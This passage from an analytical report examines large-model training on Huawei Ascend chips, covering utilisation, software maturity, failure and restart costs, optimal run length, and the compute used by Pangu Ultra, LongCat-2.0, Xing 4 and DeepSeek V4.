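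The chips also used the remaining 47.8% of kernel time poorly. Only a third of it, or about 16% of all kernel time, went to matrix multiplication, which is consistent with an MFU of under 12%. About a quarter went to DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a few selected earlier tokens. The chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle while it gathers the selected data from scattered places in memory. Thousands of tiny operations took up much of the rest. In a single step, the chip converted values between number formats 40,063 times, which took 6% of calculation time.

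A shortage of memory caused part of the communication. Each die has 64 GB, so the original settings split every layer among four dies to make the model fit, and the dies had to keep combining their results. The team split the attention layers between two dies instead. It moved the optimiser's data (the 32-bit copies and running averages) to the servers' main memory and fetched each portion just before the chip needed it. It also merged many small operations into larger ones and used an AI agent to rewrite the slowest kernels, compiling and timing each attempt on real chips. These changes nearly tripled the MFU without any new hardware.

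Sun and colleagues' 505-billion-parameter test had no pipeline. Calculation took 65.1% of each step, communication that did not overlap with calculation took 31.4%, and the chips were idle for the other 3.5%. Sending tokens to experts now took the most communication time, at 19.5% of the step, while collecting split parameters took only 2.9%. Faster links would help, but even without those communication delays or idle time, the MFU would have reached only 29%. One reason is that the chips were short of memory, so 47 of the 51 layers used recomputation, which adds as much as a third more arithmetic that MFU does not count.

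### Sparse models score low on Nvidia chips too

Beam is almost the same size as that 505-billion-parameter test model, and training it used 21% of the speed of Nvidia's GB300s, only slightly better than the test model's 19.1%. Beam's developers had to coordinate 16 times as many chips, which makes their result more impressive, but they did not need to recalculate anything because the GB300 has enough memory.

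A GB300 running at 21% of its peak does about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work, 3.5 times as much as each 910C in the test, although the two chips use similar percentages of their peaks. The GB300's 16-bit peak is 3 times the 910C's, so most of the 910C's disadvantage in this comparison comes from its lower peak speed and little from using a smaller share of it.

But one pair of models is weak evidence for parity. Beam is Reflection's first open model, and developers with more experience probably reach a higher MFU. Cunningham's estimates imply an MFU of 23% for the 950DT and 49% for the GB300, and the published measurements support the first figure better than the second. No recent sparse run on GB300s with a public MFU comes near 49%, but the American laboratories with the most experience publish very little about their runs.

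### CANN and CUDA

CANN is Huawei's software layer between an AI framework such as PyTorch and an Ascend chip. It supplies the kernels, the compiler that translates a developer's code for the chip, and the programs that move data between chips. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent.

Epoch AI attributes much of CUDA's lead to its users. Leading AI companies push Nvidia's hardware to its limits and find what slows it down, and Nvidia then fixes those problems and adapts its next chips. CANN has had fewer demanding users. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

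Ascend kernels are also harder to write. A programmer has to write separate code for the chip and the server's processor, and control by hand how data move into the chip's small local memories. Public examples are scarce, as *SLAI T-Rex* notes, whereas programmers and AI coding models can learn CUDA from a large body of open code.

The lag matters most for new kinds of model. Matrix multiplication is the same in every model, and Huawei has had years to optimise it. In the T-Rex profile, the main matrix kernels kept the matrix units more than 85% busy. DeepSeek's sparse attention was new, and its kernels performed poorly. A developer that wants to try an unusual design on Ascends may first have to write fast kernels for it.

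Nvidia's users also have these problems. Beam's developers found a fault in a widely used attention kernel when they moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and they changed the model's design partly to avoid it. They also shortened their training step by 10% by replacing one normalisation kernel, because the old one had left too little of the chip for the network software.

CANN could improve quickly. Chinese developers are short of chips, which gives them a strong reason to tune their software, and export controls push more of them towards Ascend chips. They may also share more about their models with Huawei than American companies share with Nvidia. Kernel-writing agents such as the T-Rex team's could make CUDA's large stock of human-written code less valuable. Epoch AI observes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

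### Larger clusters and 8-bit training

The MFU of a run on 50,000 or more Ascends is not public, and results from 8,192 chips may not hold at that scale. One reason is that a larger cluster trains more copies of the model, so each copy gets less of the batch, the text that the whole cluster processes in a step. With Pangu Ultra's layout and batch size, 65,536 chips would form 1,024 pipelines with two micro-batches each, and the bubble would grow from 6.8% to 37%. If nothing else changed, an MFU of 52% would fall to about 35%. The developer could enlarge the batch, but beyond some size the model learns less from each token. HyperParallel-FSDP avoids the bubble, but each copy would still have less computation to overlap with its communication.

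Small delays can also matter more on larger clusters. China Telecom's lab reserved certain processor cores in each server for training, so that other programs could not delay the instructions sent to the Ascends. This raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192, presumably because a larger cluster is more likely to have at least one late server at any moment. Other delays too small to notice on 8,192 chips could slow training significantly on 50,000.

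For a sparse model on 50,000 Ascends, an MFU of 20–30% seems a reasonable guess for steady operation. The lower end is close to what Sun and colleagues measured with little tuning for that model, and the upper end matches Pangu Ultra MoE. The best result so far is 34%, but it came from a much smaller cluster. A dense model could reach a higher MFU and so perform more FLOP in total, but most developers now prefer sparse models because they are more capable for the same compute.

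There is no public MFU figure for 8-bit (FP8) training on the Ascend 950 either. FP8 speeds up only the matrix units. In the T-Rex profile, matrix multiplication took a third of calculation time, so doubling its speed would have shortened the calculation by only a sixth.

According to its specifications, the 910C can do about 237 FLOP in BF16 for every byte its memory can deliver, and its vector units add about 6% to the speed of its matrix units. For the 950DT in FP8, the figures are about 243 FLOP and 6%. Because these ratios are nearly the same and the 950DT has a faster network connection, the 950DT's MFU measured against its FP8 peak might be close to the 910C's in BF16. If both reached 25%, a 950DT would do about 240 TFLOP/s of useful work and a 910C about 190.

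That estimate assumes equally good software, which is doubtful for a chip that has barely begun to ship. Training in 8 bits also requires extra steps to rescale values and convert them between formats, and small operations like these already slow the 910C. When the first utilization figures appear, they will depend on which peak is used, because 25% of the 950DT's FP8 peak would be 50% of its 16-bit peak.

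## Failures, restarts and how long a run can last

MFU describes a cluster only while its run is progressing. The goodput share accounts for the time the run loses to failures.

### Why one failed chip stops the others

At the end of every training step, the chips average their gradients. If one chip has failed, the others finish their own calculations and wait for results that never arrive. *FlashRecovery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recovery. With PyTorch's default settings, the chips can wait 30 minutes before the software reports a failure. The software then stops training on every server, replaces the faulty one, reconnects all the chips and loads the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimiser's data. The run has to repeat all the work done since that checkpoint.

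Larger clusters stop more often because they have more parts that can break. If failures are independent, their rates add up:

mean time between failures = 1 ÷ (failures per chip-hour × chips)

Kokolis and colleagues confirmed this relationship for jobs on more than 32 GPUs, according to *SPARe* (2026).

No failure rate per chip is public for a large Ascend run, so the estimates here use one from Nvidia's chips. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. *Checkmate* (2025) puts Meta's failure rate at 2.0 × 10^-5 per GPU-hour, or one failure per chip about every six years. At that rate, a cluster of 8,000 chips would have a failure every 6.25 hours, a cluster of 50,000 every hour, and a cluster of 250,000 every 12 minutes.

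Meta's failure rate is fairly low. A 504-GPU run in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) failed every 56.2 hours, which is 1.8 times Meta's rate per chip. Zhang and colleagues' figures for OPT-175B, an older model trained on 992 GPUs, imply a rate almost four times Meta's.

### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint takes time, so a developer that saves too often wastes time on saving, and one that saves too rarely has to repeat more work after each failure. Suppose each save pauses training for δ, the interval between saves is T, and the mean time between failures is M. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so:

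share of time lost ≈ δ/T + T/(2M)

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the standard formula:

best interval = √(2 × δ × M)

In the 504-GPU run, the developers at first saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours. They lost an average of 0.98 hours per failure over 23 failures, which is close to half the interval between saves, as the formula assumes. They could have saved about three times as often.

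At the best interval, saving and repeated work together cost one interval per failure. If a restart takes R, the goodput share is then roughly:

goodput share ≈ (M − best interval) ÷ (M + R)

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) finds a share of about 90% for jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, assuming that a save and a restart each take five minutes. The formula gives a similar result, 88–91%, with the same assumptions and Meta's Llama 3 failure rate.

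The table assumes a 30-second pause for each save. That is cautious, because current software can copy the model to the servers' main memory in a few seconds and write it to disk while training continues. The middle row of goodput shares uses a 15-minute restart, the time CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, advertises for a domestic cluster of 10,000 chips.

| | 8,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 250,000 chips |
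|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 6.25 hours | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 19 minutes | 8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Goodput share, conventional restart | 82% | 18% | under 1% |
| Goodput share, 15-minute restart | 91% | 70% | 32% |
| Goodput share, 2.5-minute recovery without checkpoints | 99% | 96% | 83% |

The conventional row extrapolates from Zhang and colleagues' measurements on Ascend chips. After the 30-minute wait, restarting took 231 seconds on 1,824 chips and 1,115 seconds on 5,472. If restart time kept growing linearly, 50,000 chips would need almost four hours to recover from each failure, including the wait.

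Restart time therefore matters more than the checkpoint interval on the largest clusters. With 15-minute restarts, 250,000 chips do only 2.3 times as much useful work as 50,000. Cutting restarts to 2.5 minutes raises this to 4.3 times. The 32% is probably too high, because another chip would often fail before the restart finished.

Zhang and colleagues recovered from failures in about 2.5 minutes on 4,800 Ascend chips. Their software checks each server continually and detects a failure within about 10 seconds. It replaces only the faulty server and keeps the others on standby. The new server copies its part of the model from a chip in another group that holds the same part, so the run repeats at most one step. But the team caused the failures deliberately, and acknowledges that the software may be slow to detect a process that has stalled without crashing.

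*ElasWave* (2025) describes software for the Ascend 910B that keeps a snapshot of every step in memory and regroups the remaining chips in under a second. Huawei's *Process-Level Online Recovery* explains how Ascend software can isolate a faulty area of a chip's memory and repeat the step without restarting.

Real runs lose more time than the formula predicts. Beam's goodput share on 6,144 chips was 77%, whereas the formula gives 93% with 15-minute restarts. A share of 70% would therefore be a good result for 50,000 Ascends. Cunningham assumes 40–75% for a domestic cluster of that size.

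### More chips and more optical links

The expected number of failures in a run depends on its total chip-hours, and slower chips need more chip-hours for the same amount of training. At 25% MFU, 910Cs would take about 15 million chip-hours to do 10^25 FLOP of useful training. GB300s would take about 6 million at the 21% MFU that Beam reached. At Meta's failure rate, the run would have about 290 failures on 910Cs and about 120 on GB300s.

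More chips also need more long cables. According to Xu, copper can connect two cabinets at most. A system that spreads over many cabinets, such as the CloudMatrix 384, therefore depends on optical links, which he said "fall short when it comes to reliability".

*UB-Mesh* (2025), a paper on a Huawei network design, estimates that a standard switched network for 8,000 chips would fail 633 times a year, or once every 13.8 hours, with 574 of those failures in optical cables. The proposed design replaces most optical cables with short electrical ones and would fail once every 98.5 hours. Assuming each repair takes 75 minutes, it would be available 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the standard network.

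Those figures are estimates and cover only the network. They also don't apply directly to Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which uses optical links between all its cabinets. *UB-mesh* (Liao, 2025), a presentation by the chief scientist of Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, reports 3.9 brief link interruptions a day in a 512-chip system. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 would have one about every four minutes. An interruption of more than a tenth of a second can crash a chip, so the SuperPoD has spare optical lanes and resends data over a second module.

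### Slow chips and silent errors

Some faults slow a run without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026) describes "gray failures", in which a component keeps working at reduced speed and slows the whole cluster, sometimes for thousands of steps. *SIGMA* (2025) reports finding two such stragglers during a 75-day run on 2,048 newly introduced accelerators. Fixing them raised throughput from 85% to 98% of its peak.

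A silent data error is a wrong result that a chip returns without reporting a fault. If the result enters a gradient, averaging spreads it to every copy of the model. A small error may disappear among the normal variations of training, but a large one can damage the model and the checkpoints saved afterwards. Developers therefore keep older checkpoints and watch for unusual changes in the loss, gradients and parameters. *SIGMA* describes tracking the average size of the experts' parameters, which revealed a problem at step 6,000 that would otherwise have made the model collapse at around step 30,000. That problem was a training instability, but a hardware error could leave similar signs.

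Error-detecting codes can catch bits that flip in memory. Arithmetic errors are harder to find because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. On a large cluster the order can vary from one attempt to the next, and a faulty chip's error may look like ordinary rounding. Deterministic operations fix the order, which lets a developer repeat a calculation on another chip of the same type and treat any difference as a fault. Meituan used both deterministic operations and bit-error detection to train LongCat-2.0 and says the run finished without a rollback.

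Software can also produce wrong numbers. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how China Telecom and Huawei checked for this before training on Ascends. They compared each operation with a more precise calculation on an ordinary processor, allowing larger differences for operations with more additions. In one project on thousands of chips, the loss curves differed between two hardware platforms. The first forward pass matched but the backward pass did not, and the team traced the difference to how the software applied weight decay, a routine shrinking of the parameters. These checks find faulty software before a run starts, but they can't catch a chip that begins to make mistakes weeks later.

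### What is known about Ascend reliability

Reports of "stable" training on Ascends often have little to do with hardware reliability. In *Pangu Ultra*, "stable" means that the loss had no sudden spikes, which the team attributes to changes in the model's normalisation and starting values. *Pangu Ultra MoE* also reports stable training, on about 6,000 chips, but gives no failure count. The long-term stability test in *SLAI T-Rex* ran for 800 fine-tuning steps on 128 chips. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of that size would have a failure about once every 16 days, so the test could easily have finished without one.

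Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence about the causes of failures. On a cluster of more than 10,000 Ascends, 59.6% of failures came from hardware and the rest from software. Network faults made up 57% of the hardware failures, and faults in the chips' memory made up another 20%. The paper does not disclose the total number of failures, so these percentages do not show whether Ascends fail more often than Nvidia's chips.

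Several of Huawei's other claims have no usable baseline. For example, Huawei (2026) says that the Atlas 950 is more reliable than "conventional clusters", without saying which ones.

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Optical links 100 times more reliable (Xu) | None |
| 70% fewer training failures a day (Huawei, cited by Cunningham) | None |
| More reliable than conventional clusters (Huawei) | None |
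| 100 times longer between failures, from 1 hour to 1 month (Liao) | 1 hour, but for an unspecified cluster |
| Network available 98.8% of the time (*UB-Mesh*) | 91.6%, estimated for a standard network |
| Recovery within 150 seconds (Zhang and colleagues) | About 49 minutes, measured on a slightly larger cluster |

Liao's figures are also inconsistent, because 100 times one hour is about four days. According to a blog post, *NPU CANN* (2026), Huawei told a conference in April 2026 that the Atlas 950 could run for 30 hours without interruption. If 30 hours is the average for a full system of 8,192 chips, it would be about five times as good as Meta's rate, but far short of a month.

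### DeepSeek's failed run

DeepSeek reportedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, despite help from Huawei's engineers. This is the best-known evidence against Ascends. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after it released R1 in January. DeepSeek kept the Ascends for inference and delayed the model.

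The Decoder and insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) both rely on one Financial Times story, which cited three unnamed people, so neither is independent confirmation. The reports mention "persistent technical issues" but don't specify the size of the cluster or whether chips failed, the network was unstable or the software gave wrong results.

The failure shows that a skilled developer with Huawei's help could not rely on Ascends for an important run in 2025. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, since Meituan has now reported a completed run on about 50,000 domestic chips.

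### When a longer run stops paying off

A developer with few chips can compensate by training for longer. A run that recovers from each failure can continue for as long as spare parts last. The limit on its length is mainly economic, because a developer commits to most of a model's design when training starts, while competitors that start later can use better methods and newer chips.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year, meaning that the same result takes a third of the compute, and that hardware provides 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date and has to decide how early to start. A run of L years does work in proportion to L, but its methods and chips are L years old when it ends:

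value of the run ∝ L × e^(−gL)

Here g is the combined rate of progress, ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 per year. The value peaks at L = 1/g, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months).

Epoch AI also found that the length of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020, based on 38 models that were each among the five largest when published. On that trend, runs would last about seven and a half months at the end of 2026 and reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027.

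Leading American laboratories seldom publish the length of their runs, and the durations that are public are much shorter. Beam's pre-training took 21.9 days, *SIGMA*'s run took 75 days, and the published failure count for Llama 3 covers 54 days. Cunningham estimates about 33 days for LongCat-2.0. Beam and LongCat-2.0 used far less compute than the largest American runs, so their durations are weak evidence of how long the largest runs last.

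The next table compares three run lengths on the same cluster, with 100 days as the baseline. The last column leaves out hardware progress, so it applies to a developer that already has its Ascend chips and cannot get better ones by waiting.

| Run length | Total FLOP | Value, if methods and chips improve | Value, if only methods improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 180 days | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
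| 300 days | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Extending a run from 100 to 180 days adds 80% to its FLOP and raises its value by 30–40%. Extending it from 180 to 300 days adds another 67% to its FLOP but raises its value by only 5–16%. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, a 300-day run would be worth less than a 180-day one.

This calculation somewhat overstates the disadvantages of long runs. A developer can improve the data or add new chips partway through, even if it can't easily change the model's design. Long runs on fewer chips also lose less time to failures. With 15-minute restarts, 50,000 chips running for 180 days would do about 22% more useful work than 90,000 chips running for 100 days, although both use the same number of chip-days.

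A long run keeps the chips from serving customers or testing new ideas, and a flaw that appears late can waste months of work. A developer short of chips should probably accept a run of about 180 days if it has no other way to reach the size it wants. A 300-day run would set a higher record in FLOP, but most of the extra compute would only make up for its older methods.

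## The largest runs completed on Chinese accelerators

Developers have disclosed enough about two large pre-training runs on Chinese chips to calculate their compute. Huawei's Pangu Ultra (2025) and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 (2026) each took about 10^25 FLOP. Huawei and China Telecom have each completed another large run without disclosing the number of training tokens, so the table gives only compute per trillion tokens for those two. All compute figures use the formula 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

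| | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE | LongCat-2.0 | Xing 4, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Developer | Huawei | Huawei | Meituan | China Telecom |
| Chip | Ascend, probably 910B | Ascend, probably 910B | Unnamed, probably 910B or 910C | Ascend 910C |
| Number of chips | 8,192 | about 6,000 | about 50,000 | 8,192 |
| Total parameters | 135 billion | 718 billion | 1.6 trillion | 285 billion |
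| Active parameters | 135 billion | 39 billion | about 48 billion | 17 billion |
| Training tokens | 13.2 trillion | undisclosed | over 35 trillion | undisclosed |
| FLOP per trillion tokens | 8.1 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| **Total FLOP** | **1.07 × 10^25** | unknown | **1.01 × 10^25** | unknown |
| Also undisclosed | Chip version, duration | Chip version, duration | Chip, duration, MFU | Duration, MFU |

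### Pangu Ultra

*Pangu Ultra* reports that Huawei trained its dense model in three phases: 12 trillion tokens of general material, 0.8 trillion with much more mathematics and code, and 0.4 trillion with more instruction examples. During the first phase, the model processed sequences of only 4,096 tokens. At that length, the attention computation that the formula leaves out would add less than 4% to the total.

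The Pangu Team put the model's training compute at about 29% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Dividing the model's total in the table by 29% gives 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama, close to Meta's published figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

The team does not say which Ascend chip it used. Each server held eight processors with 64 GB of memory apiece, which fits the 910B, and the same team simulated a 910B cluster when it designed *Pangu Ultra MoE*. If the chips were 910Bs with a matrix peak of 295 TFLOP/s, the run would have taken about 110 days at an MFU of 52% and a goodput share of 90%.

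Pangu Ultra MoE almost certainly took less compute to train than the dense model. It activates only 39 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed 46 trillion tokens to use as much. At its best reported speed of 1.46 million tokens a second, that would have taken a year of uninterrupted training.

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which an average of about 48 billion are active per token. The active number varies between 33 billion and 56 billion because some of the model's experts simply return their input unchanged, and the router can send punctuation and other easy tokens to them. According to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips*, a controller adjusts the routing to keep the average on target.

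With 35 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3% of what a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need.

LongCat-2.0 may hold the record. Meituan says it used "more than" 35 trillion tokens, and 37.2 trillion would have been enough for its training compute to pass Pangu Ultra's. LongCat-2.0's compute total also leaves out attention, which takes more compute in the part of training that used million-token texts.

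### Which chip Meituan used

Meituan says it trained on domestic "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work), but it has not named the chipmaker. Most outside analysts think the chips are Huawei's but disagree about which version.

Their main clue is the accelerators' memory. Meituan said memory was its worst bottleneck because each accelerator had substantially less than Nvidia's H800, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*. The H800 has 80 GB. Cunningham concludes that Meituan used the 64 GB version of the 910B or something similar, and rules out the 910C because it has 128 GB.

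That conclusion is too firm. Ascend software treats each of the 910C's two dies as a separate processor with 64 GB of memory, so the memory figure fits both chips if Meituan counted the same way. xyzlabs reports in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that other observers infer the 910C from the 64 GB per die and from network links of 200 gigabits per second. Links of that speed don't identify the chip either, because Pangu Ultra's cluster, probably made of 910Bs, also had them.

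The cluster's layout suggests more clearly that the chips are 910Cs. Meituan's superpods contain up to 48 machines, with a fast network inside each superpod and a slower one between superpods. If each machine holds eight chips, a full superpod has 384, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs. In Pangu Ultra's cluster, by contrast, the fast links connected only the eight chips within each server.

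The 910C therefore seems somewhat more likely than the 910B. If so, Meituan's 50,000 accelerators could be 50,000 dies in 25,000 packaged chips, rather than the 50,000 chips usually reported. The little that Meituan has said would also fit a chip from a company other than Huawei. Reuters names both Huawei and Enflame among the chipmakers that now supply Chinese AI developers.

### How long LongCat-2.0 took

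Meituan has not published the length of the run, but its model card gives a rough measure of chip-time. In the version of 30 June 2026, Meituan wrote that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours". It later changed the unit to accelerator-days, which are 24 times as long.

The run must have taken closer to millions of accelerator-days than millions of accelerator-hours. A cluster of 50,000 accelerators uses 1.2 million accelerator-hours a day, so it would use a few million in less than a week. Finishing in 5 million accelerator-hours would have required each accelerator to average 560 TFLOP/s of useful work, which is well above the 910B's peak and about three-quarters of the 910C's. "Millions of accelerator-hours" would be correct only if it meant 40 or 50 million.

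The next table estimates chip-time for three interpretations of "50,000 accelerators". The central estimates assume an MFU of 25% and a goodput share of 70%. The ranges use an MFU of 20–30% and Cunningham's goodput range of 40–75%.

| What Meituan counted | Peak of each (TFLOP/s) | Accelerator-days | Duration (days) | Range (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B chips | 295 | 2.3 million | 45 | 35–99 |
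| Single dies of 910Cs | 379 | 1.8 million | 35 | 27–77 |
| Whole 910C chips | 758 | 0.9 million | 18 | 14–38 |

The first two rows fit "millions of accelerator-days" reasonably well, but the third row's cluster of 50,000 whole 910Cs would have needed fewer than a million unless the run went badly. This is further evidence that each of Meituan's accelerators was either a 910B or half of a 910C.

Cunningham's own estimate is 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days. He assumes an MFU of 30%, the figure Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE. That is probably too high for a calculation that takes the total compute from the short formula. Pangu Ultra MoE trained at 1.46 million tokens a second on about 6,000 chips, which by that formula is about 57 TFLOP/s of useful work per chip, or only 19% of a 910B's matrix peak. The Pangu Team probably reached 30% by also counting attention and other work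 that the formula omits.

Using 57 TFLOP/s directly avoids the problem. LongCat-2.0 would then have needed about 2 million accelerator-days, or 41 days on 50,000 accelerators, excluding time lost to failures. If 70% of the time went to useful training, the run would have taken 59 days. It therefore seems most likely that the run took five to eight weeks.

### Xing 4 and its successor

China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, the largest finished Xing 4 model, with open weights in November 2026. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes the training system in detail but gives no token count. With 17 billion active parameters, the model would have needed almost 100 trillion tokens to match LongCat-2.0's compute. If it used 35 trillion, its training compute was 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of LongCat-2.0's. At an MFU of 25% and a goodput share of 90%, its 8,192 chips could have processed that many tokens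 in about a month.

The size of this run is weak evidence of what the cluster could have done. Before designing the model, the developers limited it to 300 billion total parameters and 20 billion active ones, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an account of the release by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. They wanted a model for software agents, which call a model many times in a row, so delays add up.

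The team also told 量子位 that its large domestic clusters were available more than 96% of the time, and that it had cut failure recovery time from three hours to minutes. If availability means only that the machines were working, it doesn't account for time lost to repeated work and slow restarts, so the goodput share could be lower than 96%.

China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter model in the same series on a cluster of roughly 10,000 Chinese chips, and showed the run's monitoring screens in a live broadcast in late November. The team described problems that had not appeared with the smaller model. At one point the larger model had a lower loss than the smaller one but did worse in evaluations. The team traced this to small numerical differences between the training software and the software that runs the model, and removed them layer by layer. Some data that had caused no trouble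 in the smaller run also produced spikes in the larger one.

These are software and data problems, and the team reports fixing the first. But they suggest that a successful run on 8,192 chips does not guarantee an easy one with a larger model, even on similar hardware.

China Telecom's new run is unlikely to raise the demonstrated level of compute by much. The company has not disclosed the model's active parameters or training tokens, but if both matched LongCat-2.0's, the run would take about 68 days on 10,000 910Cs at the same MFU and goodput share as above. A run with three times the compute would take nearly seven months. No developer appears to have announced a larger completed run on Chinese chips by the end of November 2026.

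### Why the record did not grow

Meituan's cluster had about six times as many processors as Pangu Ultra's, but the two runs used almost the same amount of compute. Assuming both clusters used the 910B gives a rough idea of what happened to the extra capacity.

| | Pangu Ultra | LongCat-2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 8,192 | 50,000 | 6.1 times as many |
| Average useful speed of each (TFLOP/s) | 138 | 52 | 2.7 times slower |
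| Duration (days) | 109 | 45 | 2.4 times shorter |
| **Total FLOP** | **1.07 × 10^25** | **1.01 × 10^25** | **6% less** |

LongCat-2.0's average speed was probably slower because it is a mixture-of-experts model and because a larger cluster loses more time to failures. In this calculation, the switch from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model accounts for most of the difference.

Meituan may have had good reasons to stop after several weeks. If its cluster had kept the same pace for 109 days, the run would have reached about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. To use that compute, Meituan would have needed either 85 trillion tokens or 2.4 times as many active parameters. More active parameters would have made the model slower and more expensive to run, and Meituan also serves it on Chinese chips. Meituan uses its models in a shopping and delivery app and sells LongCat-2.0 as a coding assistant, so it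 gains little from setting a compute record.

The developers most likely to attempt a record also have Nvidia chips. Cunningham observes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve these for their most important training runs. The runs in the first table therefore come from a chip designer, a delivery company and a telecoms carrier. That could change if Nvidia chips become harder to get.

A less favourable explanation is that Meituan could not have kept 50,000 accelerators productive for much longer. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, which counts against this, but it has not published the failure rate or the time lost to restarts. Pangu Ultra's run probably lasted more than three months, though on a cluster with a sixth as many processors. Nobody has yet documented a run that long on as many Chinese chips as Meituan used.

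Two runs are also too few to establish a trend. A developer who ran LongCat-2.0's cluster for as long as Pangu Ultra trained could have more than doubled the record in 2026 without better chips, so the lack of growth in total compute is weak evidence of a technical limit.

### What DeepSeek V4 used Ascends for

News stories often say that a company "trained" a model on Huawei's Ascend chips when the chips did only part of the work. The distinction matters most for DeepSeek V4, probably the best-known model linked to Huawei's hardware.

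DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two versions, Pro and the smaller Flash, and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei said its chips were also used for part of Flash's training, according to Particle News' *DeepSeek debuts V4 preview with 1M-token context tuned for Huawei chips*. Cunningham points out that Huawei did not specify which part. It could have been fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or the generation of synthetic data rather than pre-training.

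*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post two months later, reported that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. Meituan released LongCat-2.0 at the end of the same month. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on Ascends. If it had, the run would probably have tied the record too, because V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, almost the same number as LongCat-2.0.

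A separate project has caused some confusion. In June 2026 a team from Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had already pre-trained, on at least 1,000 910Cs (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, by Feng (2026)). *SLAI T-Rex* describes how the team adapted the model to operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Some of this work was "continued pre-training", in which a finished model is trained further to predict the next token in new text. Despite its name, continued pre-training is a small addition to a model that already works.

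The team completed more than 1,500 steps at about 27 seconds each, with an MFU of 34.9%, according to 快科技's news report on the project, *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026). On 1,000 chips, 1,500 such steps take 11 hours and about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. The fine-tuning data included just 3,000 examples of mathematical modelling.

The project was still a difficult test because the team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, so the chips had to hold the optimiser's data and exchange gradients, as they would in pre-training. It shows that Ascend software can handle a training step for a model of that size, but it is much weaker evidence that tens of thousands of chips could repeat the step for months.

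Figures from this project also seem to appear in accounts of LongCat-2.0. xyzlabs lists an MFU of over 30% and a 14% improvement in the efficiency of key operators among Meituan's results, but 快科技 gives the same two figures for the V4-Pro project. Cunningham found no disclosed utilisation figure for LongCat-2.0, so the 30% is probably misattributed and should not count as evidence of how well Meituan's cluster performed.

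### How Chinese the chips were

Chinese companies designed the chips used in all four runs in the first table, so the chips are "Chinese-made" in the broadest sense. For LongCat-2.0, the evidence for this is Meituan's description of the chips as domestic.

None of the runs has been shown to meet the second meaning, which requires logic dies made in China, because the developers have not said where the dies in their clusters came from. A cluster of 8,192 chips could easily contain only SMIC dies, only TSMC dies or a mixture.

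The accelerators in the three runs on 910Bs and 910Cs were not Chinese-made in the strictest sense, because both chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory. The same is true of LongCat-2.0 if it was trained on either chip. Among Huawei's chips, only the 950 generation could support an all-Chinese run, and no developer has announced completing a large pre-training run on it.

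## Sharing one run among several data centres

A developer that needs more chips than any one site can offer could train a single model across several connected sites. In the United States, the main reason to consider this is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that power companies struggle to supply several gigawatts to one place but could more easily supply a few hundred megawatts to each of many.

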